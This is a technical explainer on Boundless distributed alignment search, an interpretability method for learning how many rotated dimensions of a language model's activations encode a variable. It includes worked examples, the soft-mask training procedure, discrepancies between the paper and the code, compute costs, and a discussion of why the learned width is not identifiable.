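# Boundless distributed alignment search: learning how many dimensions a neural network uses for a variable

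## Swapping part of a network's internal state, and the question of how large a part

Boundless distributed alignment search (Boundless DAS) is a method for locating a piece of information inside a trained neural network and learning how much of the network's internal state carries it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks' computations into human-readable algorithms. It extends distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS requires researchers to choose in advance how large a part of the internal state to examine. Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed that requirement in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

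Both methods work by copying part of the network's internal state from one input into its processing of another and observing the effect on the answer.

### Copying one variable between two inputs

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token. An activation is a vector of d numbers, or a point in a space with d dimensions, and each number is the value of one neuron. Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096.

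Those 4,096 numbers are unlabeled. To test whether they hold a particular piece of information, a researcher first proposes a high-level model of what the network does. This model is a small, readable algorithm with named variables.

Wu and colleagues did this for a task they call price tagging, in which they instruct Alpaca to answer yes if an amount lies between two limits and no otherwise. One high-level model of the task computes a true-or-false variable, "the amount is above the lower limit", and answers yes if that variable is true and the amount is also below the upper limit. Another computes the midpoint between the limits and answers yes if the amount is no further from the midpoint than half the distance between the limits. Both algorithms answer every input correctly, so the network's answers alone cannot show which of them, if either, describes its inner workings.

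An interchange intervention can. It uses two inputs: the base, which the network is processing, and the source, from which the researcher copies something. On the high-level model the researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets one variable to the value it has on the source. The answer that comes out is the counterfactual label. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the copied variable is "above the lower limit":

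| | Limits | Amount | Above lower limit | Below upper limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | false | true | No |
| Source | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 | true | false | No |
| Base, with the variable copied from the source | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | true (copied) | true | Yes |

The counterfactual label is "Yes", although the correct answer to each input on its own is "No". This makes the pair a good test, because a network will output "No" if the swap has no effect on its answer or if it simply copies the source's answer. Under the rival algorithm, the researcher instead copies the source's midpoint, 6.00, into the base. The amount, 1.50, is 4.50 away from that midpoint, more than the permitted 2.50, so the label is "No".

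To perform the matching operation on the network, the researcher runs it on the source and records its activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the network on the base, overwrites part of the activation at the same layer and token with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the network answers "Yes", the overwritten part behaved as the variable "above the lower limit" should for this pair.

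A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the counterfactual label. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) supplies the theory behind this score. It counts an algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network when interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network have equivalent effects, and IIA measures how close the two come to this. The paper also notes that IIA equals ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses IIA to score its alignments.

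### Why single neurons are the wrong thing to swap

Early work on these swaps chose groups of neurons in the activation to overwrite, which assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues saw no reason to expect this. The next layer of a network usually computes weighted sums of the activation, so it can use a variable spread across a thousand neurons as easily as one stored in a single neuron. A neuron can also contribute to several variables at once.

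Geiger, Wu and colleagues show the consequence on a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its activation has two numbers, which mix the inputs through a rotation by 20 degrees (the cosine of 20° is about 0.94 and the sine about 0.34):

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

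The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is greater than zero. It gets all four inputs right:

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The high-level model has two variables, "the first input is true" and "the second input is true", and outputs "true" when both hold. Suppose the first neuron, h₁, carries the first variable, and let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the source makes both variables true, so the counterfactual label is "true". In the network, which solves the task perfectly, copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false" and the swap fails.

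The failure is easy to miss. Four possible bases and four possible sources make sixteen interventions on the first variable, and copying h₁ gives the right answer in fifteen of them, an IIA of 94%. It fails only on the pair above.

Now change the coordinates before swapping. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees gives two new numbers:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$$

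Substituting the definitions of h₁ and h₂ shows that y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. The variable that was spread across both neurons is now a single coordinate. For the same pair, the base has rotated activation (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Copying only y₁ turns the base's into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, which means "true", as the label requires. All sixteen interventions now succeed, so IIA is 100%. The network has not changed, so the earlier failure came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

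### Distributed alignment search with a fixed size

In a real network, nobody knows the right angle beforehand, and the rotation acts in thousands of dimensions instead of two. DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that is also used to train neural networks. It keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts only the rotation, which is a d × d orthogonal matrix R. An orthogonal matrix turns the space without stretching it, and its inverse undoes the turn exactly, so any part of the activation that the researcher does not swap comes back unchanged. For Alpaca, d is 4,096, so R has about 16.8 million entries.

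Before training, the researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number k. For each pair of inputs, the procedure rotates both activations, replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here m is a list of d weights, with ones in the first k places and zeros after them, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network computes its answer from the altered activation ĥ. Gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss then adjusts R to raise the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual label. After training, the researcher computes IIA on new pairs.

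The k swapped dimensions form the subspace that the researcher hypothesizes encodes the variable. Always swapping the first k coordinates does not limit the search, because R can rotate any k-dimensional subspace onto them. If the high-level model has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. Training determines the direction of the subspace, but the researcher chooses its size.

DAS was a large advance on searching through groups of neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and DAS does not have to try any of them. But it still assumes that the variable occupies a flat (linear) subspace. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn that networks may also hold information in curved arrangements that no rotation can isolate, and they cite an example in simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

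### The problem of size

Geiger, Wu and colleagues said openly that the number of dimensions per variable remained a setting to choose by hand. The two-neuron network shows why the choice matters. With k = 0 the swap copies nothing, and the network gives the base's own answer; that matches the counterfactual label in 12 of the 16 interventions, or 75%. With k = 2 the swap copies the whole activation, including the second variable, which should have stayed as it was in the base. The network then gives the source's answer, and IIA is again 75%. Only k = 1, with the right rotation, reaches 100%. (The arithmetic also shows that a swap can do nothing whatever and still score well above zero, so an IIA means little without a baseline beside it.)

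With two dimensions, it is easy to try every size. In Alpaca, k has 4,096 possible values for each variable at each site (one layer and one token position). Wu and colleagues write that DAS should in principle run once for each size, but that this is infeasible, so researchers pick a few sizes by rule of thumb, "which risks missing genuine structure". Each of their own training runs took about an hour and a half on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If a fixed-size run took as long, trying every k for one variable at one site would take 6,144 hours on that processor, or more than eight months. Wu and colleagues examined seven layers and many token positions, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

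So in practice, people guess the size. For BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per activation, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a single dimension because its variables are binary. One dimension is enough to record true or false, but a network may use more. If different later parts of the network read the variable along different directions, a one-dimensional swap changes the value for some of them and leaves the old value in place for the rest.

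Recent descriptions of DAS treat the hand-set size as part of its definition. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call the matrix that picks out the swapped dimensions "manually defined", and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that the researcher must choose the division into subspaces before DAS starts and keep it fixed. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) says that standard DAS requires a manual search over k, and instead uses a learned mask, as Boundless DAS does, to adjust the size and the rotation together.

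A full sweep over k may be unnecessary. If the score hardly changes between k = 60 and k = 70, a coarse grid of sizes is enough, and learning k is mostly a convenience. How much the score depends on k varies with the network and the variable, and can only be determined by experiment.

The k that gives the best score can be larger than the number of dimensions the network uses to store the variable. Suppose the two-neuron example has a third neuron, h₃, which the output formula ignores. Copying y₁ alone still gives an IIA of 100%, and so does copying y₁ together with h₃, because h₃ has no effect on the answer. With k = 0 or k = 3, the IIA falls back to 75%. So k = 1 and k = 2 tie for the best score, but only k = 1 describes how the network stores the variable. A researcher who tried only k = 2 would get a perfect score and wrongly believe that the variable takes up two dimensions instead of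 one.

This confusion is a minor risk with fixed-size DAS, where the researcher clearly chooses k. Boundless DAS learns the size, so the result looks like a measurement. Wu and colleagues partly treat it as one, since a stated aim of their experiments on learned sizes was to explore the dimensionality "actually needed to represent the abstract variables".

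## How the size is learned: the soft mask, its temperature and the training loop

Boundless DAS keeps the rotation, the swap and the counterfactual labels of fixed-size DAS. It changes only m, the list of k ones followed by zeros that marks the coordinates to copy. Gradient descent cannot adjust k, because it relies on how the loss responds to very small changes in a parameter and k must be a whole number. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 switches the fourth coordinate from the base's value to the source's, with no step in between. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced k with a boundary b that can take any value between 0 and d, and replaced the sudden drop from ones to zeros with a slope. They adapted the idea from work on neural networks that approximate solutions to partial differential equations.

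### The soft mask

For a block of coordinates that runs from b_start to b_end, the weight on coordinate i is

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_{\text{start}}}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{end}}-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The factor containing b_start is close to 1 well past the start of the block, and the factor containing b_end is close to 1 well before its end, so their product is large only inside the block. The temperature β sets how gradual the two edges are. With a single variable, the block starts at 0 and ends at the boundary b, so b is the only number in the mask that training has to find.

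Take an activation of eight numbers and a boundary of 3.5. At temperature 2, the weight on coordinate 3 is σ(1.5) × σ(0.25) = 0.818 × 0.562 = 0.460. At temperature 0.1 it is σ(30) × σ(5) = 0.993. The whole mask looks like this:

| Coordinate | Weight at temperature 2 | Weight at temperature 0.1 | After snapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.497 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.993 | 1 |
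| 4 | 0.386 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.144 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0 |

At temperature 2, every coordinate gets less than half its value from the source, and the last one, far outside the block, still gets 9%. At temperature 0.1, the mask is nearly the same as the one fixed-size DAS would use for k = 3.

### The weighted swap and the loss

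During training, the swap mixes the two activations in the proportions that the mask gives. Wu and colleagues allow several variables, each with its own source input and its own mask:

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_j m_j\big)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + \sum_j m_j\circ R\,h_{\text{source},j}\Big)$$

With one variable, this is the fixed-size DAS formula, except that m can contain fractions. Suppose coordinate 4 is 2.0 on the base and 10.0 on the source. The mixed value is 2.0 + 0.386 × 8.0 = 5.09 at temperature 2 and 2.05 at temperature 0.1.

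The value 5.09 comes from neither input, and the network may never produce it on real text. It also has no counterpart in the high-level model, where "the amount is above the lower limit" is either true or false. The soft swap is for training, and researchers have to compute the score they report with a swap that either copies each coordinate entirely or leaves it alone.

The loss is again cross-entropy (CE) against the counterfactual label. Wu and colleagues minimize

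$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{network's answer after the weighted swap},\ \text{counterfactual label}\big)$$

over the rotation R and the boundary b together. For a single pair, CE is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Because b now enters the loss smoothly, one backward pass through the frozen network yields a gradient for both R and b.

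### Why a block at the front is enough

The mask can select only a run of neighbouring coordinates that starts at the front. As in fixed-size DAS, this excludes no subspace, because R is free. Each rotated coordinate is the product of the activation with one row of R, so if the variable sits in coordinates 2, 5 and 7, moving those rows to the top gives another orthogonal matrix that puts the same three numbers in places 1 to 3. (An odd reordering turns a rotation into a mirror image. Flipping the sign of one row turns it back and leaves the swap unchanged.)

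The altered activation is also the same in both cases. Write r_i for row i of R. With a mask of k ones followed by zeros, the swap reduces to

$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i\le k} r_i\,\big(r_i\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. It does not even depend on which perpendicular unit vectors span the subspace, so turning the rows within the block changes nothing.

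With a soft mask, each term is multiplied by its weight m_i, and the order of the directions matters. A direction that carries much of the variable lowers the loss more in a position with weight 0.9 than in one with weight 0.2, so gradient descent tends to move it toward positions with higher weights. R then orders the directions roughly by how much of the variable they carry, and b sets the cut-off.

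Gradient descent may fail to reach the best solution that exists. Wu and colleagues give this as their reason for running each experiment with three random seeds and reporting the best result.

### What moves the boundary, and why it slows down

The gradient on b shows why training has to begin with a soft edge. Let g_i be the rate at which the loss changes as more of coordinate i comes from the source; it is negative when copying that coordinate helps. By the chain rule,

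$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial b}, \qquad \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial b} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i}{\beta}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right)\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Away from the start of the block, the factor σ(i/β) is close to 1, which leaves a bell-shaped curve centred on the boundary, with height 1/(4β) and total area 1. So the gradient is a weighted average of g_i over the coordinates near the boundary. The boundary moves outward if copying these coordinates helps on average, and inward if it does harm.

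In the eight-coordinate example at temperature 2, every coordinate influences the boundary, with weights between 0.04 and 0.11. At temperature 0.1, coordinates 3 and 4 have weights of 0.066 each, and coordinates 2 and 5 have weights of about three millionths. The weights total 0.13, compared with nearly 1 for a wide bell. A very useful direction in coordinate 6 would then have almost no influence on the boundary, and only a change in R could bring it into the block. The gradient becomes large again if b drifts exactly onto a coordinate, where the weight is 2.5, but little pushes b there from halfway between two coordinates.

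Wu and colleagues therefore anneal the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. The mask's sigmoid edge falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a distance of about 4.4 (2 ln 9) times the temperature. At 50, the edge spans about 220 dimensions, roughly 5% of Alpaca's 4,096, and all of them influence how the boundary moves. At 0.1, it spans 0.44 of a dimension.

A high temperature lowers the weights throughout a narrow block, because both edges of the block are soft. The largest weight in a block of width b is in the middle and equals σ(b/2β) squared. For a block of 200 dimensions at temperature 50 that is 0.78, so the swap cannot copy any coordinate completely. Early in training, narrow blocks therefore have a higher loss than they would with a sharp mask, which can push the boundary to widen.

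When the mask's edge narrows depends on the temperature schedule. In the published code the temperature falls linearly, so the edge is still 110 dimensions wide halfway through training. It narrows to under ten dimensions only in the last 4% of training and to under one dimension in the last 0.3%, which is two or three updates in a run of the paper's length. The range of dimensions that influence the boundary thus shrinks gradually over the whole run, and the boundary nearly freezes, as in the example above, only at the very end. The rotation therefore does almost all of its learning under a soft mask.

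For the evaluation, Wu and colleagues snap the mask, rounding every weight to 0 or 1. Each rotated coordinate then belongs either to the variable's subspace or to the remainder, as the theory behind IIA requires. After annealing, rounding changes little, affecting at most one or two coordinates beside the edge. Without annealing, rounding could set the whole mask to zero, as it would in the example at temperature 2, where all eight weights are below one half.

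### The recipe

In each experiment, Wu and colleagues generate a new set of 20,000 training pairs for each seed and go through it three times, which takes about 940 updates of 64 pairs each. They use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter usually moves by no more than its learning rate in one update. They set the learning rate to 0.001 for the rotation and 0.01 for the boundary, using the higher rate to speed up convergence.

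Gradient descent cannot change the 16.8 million entries of R freely, because after one such step the matrix would no longer be orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix of this size has only about 8.4 million independent entries. Wu and colleagues use a routine from the PyTorch library that computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers using a matrix exponential. The exponential requires several copies of the matrix in memory, so training a rotation takes more memory than training an ordinary weight matrix of the same size.

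Every 200 steps they score the current rotation on 200 separate pairs, and they keep the best one for a final test on 1,000 others. At an accuracy near 90%, a score on 200 pairs has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the choice among several good checkpoints is partly luck. Choosing the best of three seeds can also inflate the result. If they picked the seed by its score on the 1,000 test pairs, that would add about 0.8 of a percentage point even if the runs were equally good. This is small compared with the gap they report between their best and worst high-level models, which score 0.90 and 0.70.

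For the variables "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", the experiments used two adjacent blocks and, for simplicity, forced them to have the same width, so training finds one number instead of two. If one variable needed 100 dimensions and the other 300, a common width would be too large for the first or too small for the second, and the results could not show the difference. Each block can take up at most half of the activation. Each training pair swaps only one of the two variables, so it needs only one source input.

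### Where the paper and the code differ

Anyone who wants to repeat the method will probably use pyvene, an open-source Python library for interventions on neural networks, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, presented with ready-made classes for fixed-size and Boundless DAS. Wu (2023), in *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial for the library, reproduces the lower-limit experiment. Its settings follow the paper's in most respects but not in the loss:

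| | Paper | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy plus 1.0 × boundary |
| Training pairs | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 3 |
| Updates | about 940 | about 375 |
| Temperature | 50 to 0.1 | 50 to 0.1, in a straight line |
| Learning rates | 0.001 and 0.01 | the same, with a warm-up and a linear decay |
| Time | about 1.5 hours | 23 minutes |

The extra term is a boundary penalty, which favors a narrower block even where more width does no harm. Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023) use the same line of code in *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, a second tutorial on the same task. The boundless DAS paper does not include the term in its objective or training details. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* follows that paper's recipe closely in pyvene, with the same temperatures, learning rates and number of passes, and gives the objective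 as cross-entropy alone. The widths in both papers therefore presumably came from training without a penalty, although pyvene's own example includes one.

The paper and the code also appear to measure the boundary in different units. In the paper's formula, b is a position between 0 and d. If the code used that unit, Adam could move the boundary by fewer than ten of the 4,096 dimensions in about 940 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, and the method would hardly search. The tutorial's log also shows a loss of 0.35 at the end of training, with the penalty included, so the boundary cannot be a number in the hundreds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which applies Boundless DAS to small Pythia language models, stores the boundary as a fraction between 0 and 1. On that scale, a step of 0.01 is 41 of Alpaca's dimensions, and the boundary can cross the whole activation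 in about a hundred updates. That study weights the penalty at 0.05, a twentieth of the tutorials' value, trains for 500 steps and allows at most 128 candidate dimensions.

The gradient from cross-entropy fades as the mask hardens, but the penalty's gradient is 1.0 at every temperature. The learning rate also stays high in Wu's tutorial, because the script schedules the decay over 1,500 steps but advances the schedule only once every four steps, so the rate ends at about 83% of its peak. In that code, the boundary can therefore keep moving inward during the last updates instead of freezing, because the cross-entropy gradient barely opposes the penalty by then.

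In one run, the stored boundary appears to have fallen below zero, which the paper's formula does not allow. The log that Wu, Du and Pimentel print shows a final batch of 16 pairs with an accuracy of 0.75 and a total loss of 0.12. Each of the four wrong answers contributes at least 0.69 in cross-entropy, because the network gave the correct label a probability of one half or less. Averaged over the batch, that is at least 0.17, so the total could be lower only if the penalty, and therefore the boundary, was negative. The run was at a token position that they later use as a control, where a block of width zero is a reasonable outcome. Still, a negative boundary means that the stored number is not always a width.

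Smaller differences could mislead someone who works from the paper alone. Its appendix prints simplified pseudocode that rotates the base's activation but not the source's, so taken literally it would add raw neuron values to rotated coordinates. The formula in the main text rotates both, so the omission is almost certainly a mistake. The pseudocode also calls its mask function with three arguments where the function takes four, and would not run as printed. It counts coordinates from 0, so when a block starts at 0, the weight on coordinate 0 cannot exceed one half at any temperature, and only snapping determines whether the swap includes it. This hardly matters in a wide block, but it would for a variable that occupies a single dimension.

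The tutorial's script also doesn't round the mask before its final test. It leaves the temperature at its last value, about 0.2, where the mask's edge is already narrower than one dimension. The tutorial's test accuracy is 0.96 at layer 15. The paper's best for the same variable is 0.90 over all the sites it examined, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the model got 92% of the plain task right in the tutorial and 85% in the paper.

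### Does one run really replace thousands?

According to Wu and colleagues, the computation DAS needs is proportional to n × m, where n is the number of dimensions and m the number of variables, while Boundless DAS needs computation proportional to m alone. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for example, describes the procedure that Boundless DAS is meant to replace, in which the researcher trains separately with different sizes and keeps the rotation and size with the best results.

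The claim is right about the number of training runs, if the alternative is to try every size, but each run of Boundless DAS learns more parameters. It has to learn a complete rotation, which has n² entries, because nobody knows in advance how many of its rows the block will need. Fixed-size DAS needs only the k rows that it swaps. The implementation of DAS in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only those k vectors, and pyvene has a class for the same purpose. For 128 dimensions of Alpaca's activation, those vectors contain about 524,000 numbers, 1/32 as many as the complete rotation.

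The realistic alternative is a coarse grid of sizes. Doubling from 1 to 2,048 gives twelve sizes to train. The full size of 4,096 needs no training, because copying the whole activation gives the same result under any rotation. The twelve runs learn 4,095 vectors in total, one fewer than the full rotation in Boundless DAS, so the number of learned parameters is about the same. Each run learns at most 2,048 of those vectors, so it uses less memory than Boundless DAS.

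A smaller rotation does not shorten the time each run spends sending pairs of inputs through a network of 7 billion parameters. All of the experiments took Wu and colleagues roughly two weeks on sixteen A100s. If a fixed-size run took as long as theirs, repeating the experiments at twelve sizes would take about 24 weeks. Boundless search is therefore up to twelve times faster than a coarse grid, and it is thousands of times faster only when compared with trying every size, which would be impractical. Both methods need several seeds, so using three does not change the ratio. The grid takes longer but gives a score at each size, whereas one Boundless run gives a single width and its score.

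The complete rotation also limits how far the method scales. Wu and colleagues calculate that it would have 205 million entries for Bloom-176B, which has 14,336 numbers per activation. They judge this feasible if the rotation has a graphics processor to itself and the network is split across others. A rotation over ten of Alpaca's tokens at once would have 1.6 billion entries, too many for an A100. The pronoun study used about 150 hours of A100 time in all and trained Boundless DAS at every second layer of six models with up to 13 billion parameters. It didn't have enough compute to search the layers this way in models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, so it chose the layer by swapping whole activations on 200 examples, without training a rotation.

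### One learned weight per dimension

With a single boundary, the rotation has to place all the directions to be swapped next to each other. The alternative is to learn a separate number for each coordinate. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that measures how well interpretability methods separate different facts inside a language model, calls this differential binary masking. The weight on coordinate i is σ(μ_i/T), where μ_i is the learned number and T is a temperature that falls during training. The swap mixes base and source in these proportions, as in Boundless DAS. Since each weight is independent of its neighbours, the mask can select coordinates 2, 5 and 7 without the ones between them.

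In this form the method works on plain neurons without a rotation, so it learns only d numbers instead of the d² entries of R. It also has the weakness of swapping neurons instead of rotated coordinates. In the two settings that *RAVEL* tests, masking scored 52.2 and 49.8 out of 100, DAS scored 56.5 and 57.3, and swapping the whole activation scored 40.5 and 39.5. Masking therefore achieves much of DAS's improvement over swapping the whole activation, and the rotation adds another four to eight points.

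The loss in *RAVEL* includes a term meant to keep the mask sparse, λ times the sum of the absolute values of μ. As written, this term pulls each μ_i toward zero, where the sigmoid equals one half, so it pushes fully off coordinates toward the middle as well as fully on ones. The boundary term in the pyvene tutorials instead penalizes width directly.

Wu (2024), in *IOI with Masked Interventions*, implemented the same penalty and applied it to GPT-2, an early language model with 768 numbers per activation. The task is to name the right one of two people at the end of a sentence. The temperature fell from 0.01 to one ten-millionth. At the end the weights added up to 534.7, about 70% of the activation, and the accuracy was 0.58. Because the sum is not a whole number, at least one weight was still strictly between 0 and 1, even at that temperature. The run gave neither a small set of neurons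 nor a good score, but it is a demonstration at one layer and one token, so it is poor evidence about the method in general.

The two ideas can also be combined, as in the sigmoid mask on rotated coordinates in Stanford NLP's pyvene library (*pyvene.models.interventions*). With a free rotation, this adds no solutions, since reordering the rows can move the ones in any mask to the front, but it changes how training reaches a solution. The gradient on each μ_i depends only on that coordinate's g_i, not on its position, so a useful direction can switch on without a boundary having to reach it. The size of the subspace is then the number of mask weights that end at 1.

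## What the training objective can determine about size

A run of Boundless DAS produces a width, but the training objective limits what that width can mean. Cross-entropy depends only on the network's answers after the swap. If two blocks of different sizes lead to the same probabilities on every training pair, they have the same loss, so the objective does not favor the smaller one.

### Directions that cost nothing to include

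The swap changes the base's activation along each direction in the block by the difference between the source's value and the base's, so it changes nothing along a direction that has the same value on both inputs. Every price-tagging prompt uses the same English template, and only three amounts vary. A direction that records the prompt's language therefore has the same value on both inputs in every pair, and swapping it leaves the activation unchanged.

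A direction can also differ between the inputs and have no effect because no later layer uses it, like the neuron h₃ in the three-neuron version of the worked example. Grant and colleagues define the set of all such directions. Let ψ stand for the layers that come after the swap and X for a set of activations. The behavioral null-space is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X)=\{v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for every } x\in X\}$$

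Adding any of these vectors to any activation in X leaves the output unchanged. The set of vectors depends on X, because a vector that has no effect on the output in the contexts a researcher tests can still change it in others.

Suppose that one of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions carries "above the lower limit", another carries "below the upper limit", and the other 4,094 are constant or unused. To reproduce the labels for the first variable, the block must include the first direction and leave out the second, which every width from 1 to 4,095 can do with the same loss. If both variables get blocks of equal width, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, every width from 1 to 2,048 works. Inside that range the gradient on the boundary is zero, because it averages the effects of nearby coordinates and none of them has an effect. The boundary then stays where it entered the range, so two runs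 with different starting points can end with very different widths and equally good scores.

In real activations, swapping many dimensions can have almost the same effect as swapping one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares fixed-size DAS at 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions in more than a thousand combinations of model and task. For each model, the median effect of a larger swap is between 0.97 and 1.01 times the effect of a one-dimensional swap.

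The training objective doesn't determine the coordinates inside the block either, since rotating the block's rows leaves the swap unchanged. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a more general result in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. Any invertible change inside a block, including a nonlinear one, preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks. The coordinates can then be reordered too, as long as the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction. The authors conclude that complete blocks are stable units to intervene on, but the coordinates inside them are not. The theorem takes the blocks as given, though. The paper's definition of a block lets the map from the block to its concept ignore some coordinates, so a block can still qualify with a spare coordinate added.

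*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows a term from causal inference, calling a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Two blocks that differ by a spare direction pass the same swap tests but have different widths, so swap tests alone do not identify the width.

Cross-entropy is a somewhat stricter measure than IIA. If an extra direction raises the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.95, the loss falls by about 0.05 while IIA stays the same. In the experiments in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), a small subspace carries most of the task signal, and directions outside it probably carry auxiliary information such as calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy). Training can therefore add such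 directions to the block even though they contribute nothing to the reported IIA.

### How the training pairs limit the width

The counterfactual labels keep the block from taking over the whole activation. To see which pairs do this, assume that the activation carries everything the answer depends on, so that copying all of it produces the source's answer. An amount can be below its range, inside it or above it, which gives nine combinations of base and source. For the variable "above the lower limit", the label is yes if the source's amount is above its lower limit and the base's amount is below its upper limit. In four of the nine combinations, the label equals both the base's own answer and the source's. These are the other five:

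| Base amount | Source amount | Counterfactual label | Answer if nothing is copied | Answer if everything is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below | inside | Yes | No | Yes |
| below | above | Yes | No | No |
| inside | below | No | Yes | No |
| inside | above | Yes | Yes | No |
| above | inside | No | No | Yes |

Copying the whole activation gives the wrong answer in three combinations, all of which include an amount above the upper limit. If a researcher sampled only amounts below or inside the range, copying the whole activation would always give the right answer. The full width would then tie for the lowest loss, and the data would not limit the block's size. Even with all nine combinations, the three failures raise the loss only for blocks that contain the direction for "below the upper limit", and they don't limit how many constant or unused directions a block includes.

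Some common training data does not limit the width. In *RAVEL*, the DAS objective uses the source entity's attribute as the label. If the base mentions Tokyo, the source mentions Paris and the question asks for the country, the label is France. Copying the entire activation for the city also gives France, so this objective never favors a narrow block. This does no harm for DAS, because the size is set by hand in the benchmark, but the same training pairs would not push a learned boundary inward. Adding pairs that ask about something else, such as the language, and require the base's answer, Japanese, fixes this.

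An imperfect rotation can also push the boundary inward. If the rotation is random, a block covering a share w/d of the activation contains, on average, the same share of the squared length of any given direction. A block covering half the activation then contains on average half the squared length of the upper-limit direction, and one covering 5% contains 5%. Until training has rotated that direction out of the block, a narrower block overwrites less of the information that should stay from the base. This may be why a boundary can shrink without a penalty on width. The effect fades as the rotation improves, so the width at which the boundary stops shrinking partly reflects how well the rotation has trained.

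### What a penalty charges per dimension

A boundary penalty breaks the tie between widths by adding to the loss for every dimension used. The size of the penalty is easiest to judge in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. The loss on a pair rises by one nat when the probability of the correct label falls by a factor of e, about 2.72.

At the weight of 1.0 used in Wu's tutorial, each dimension adds 1/4,096, or about 0.00024 nats, to the loss if the boundary is a share of the 4,096 dimensions. Training keeps a dimension only if dropping it would raise the average cross-entropy by more than this very small amount. The average rises by that much if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9000 to 0.8998 on every pair, or if it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on one pair in 9,000, which adds 2.2 nats for that pair.

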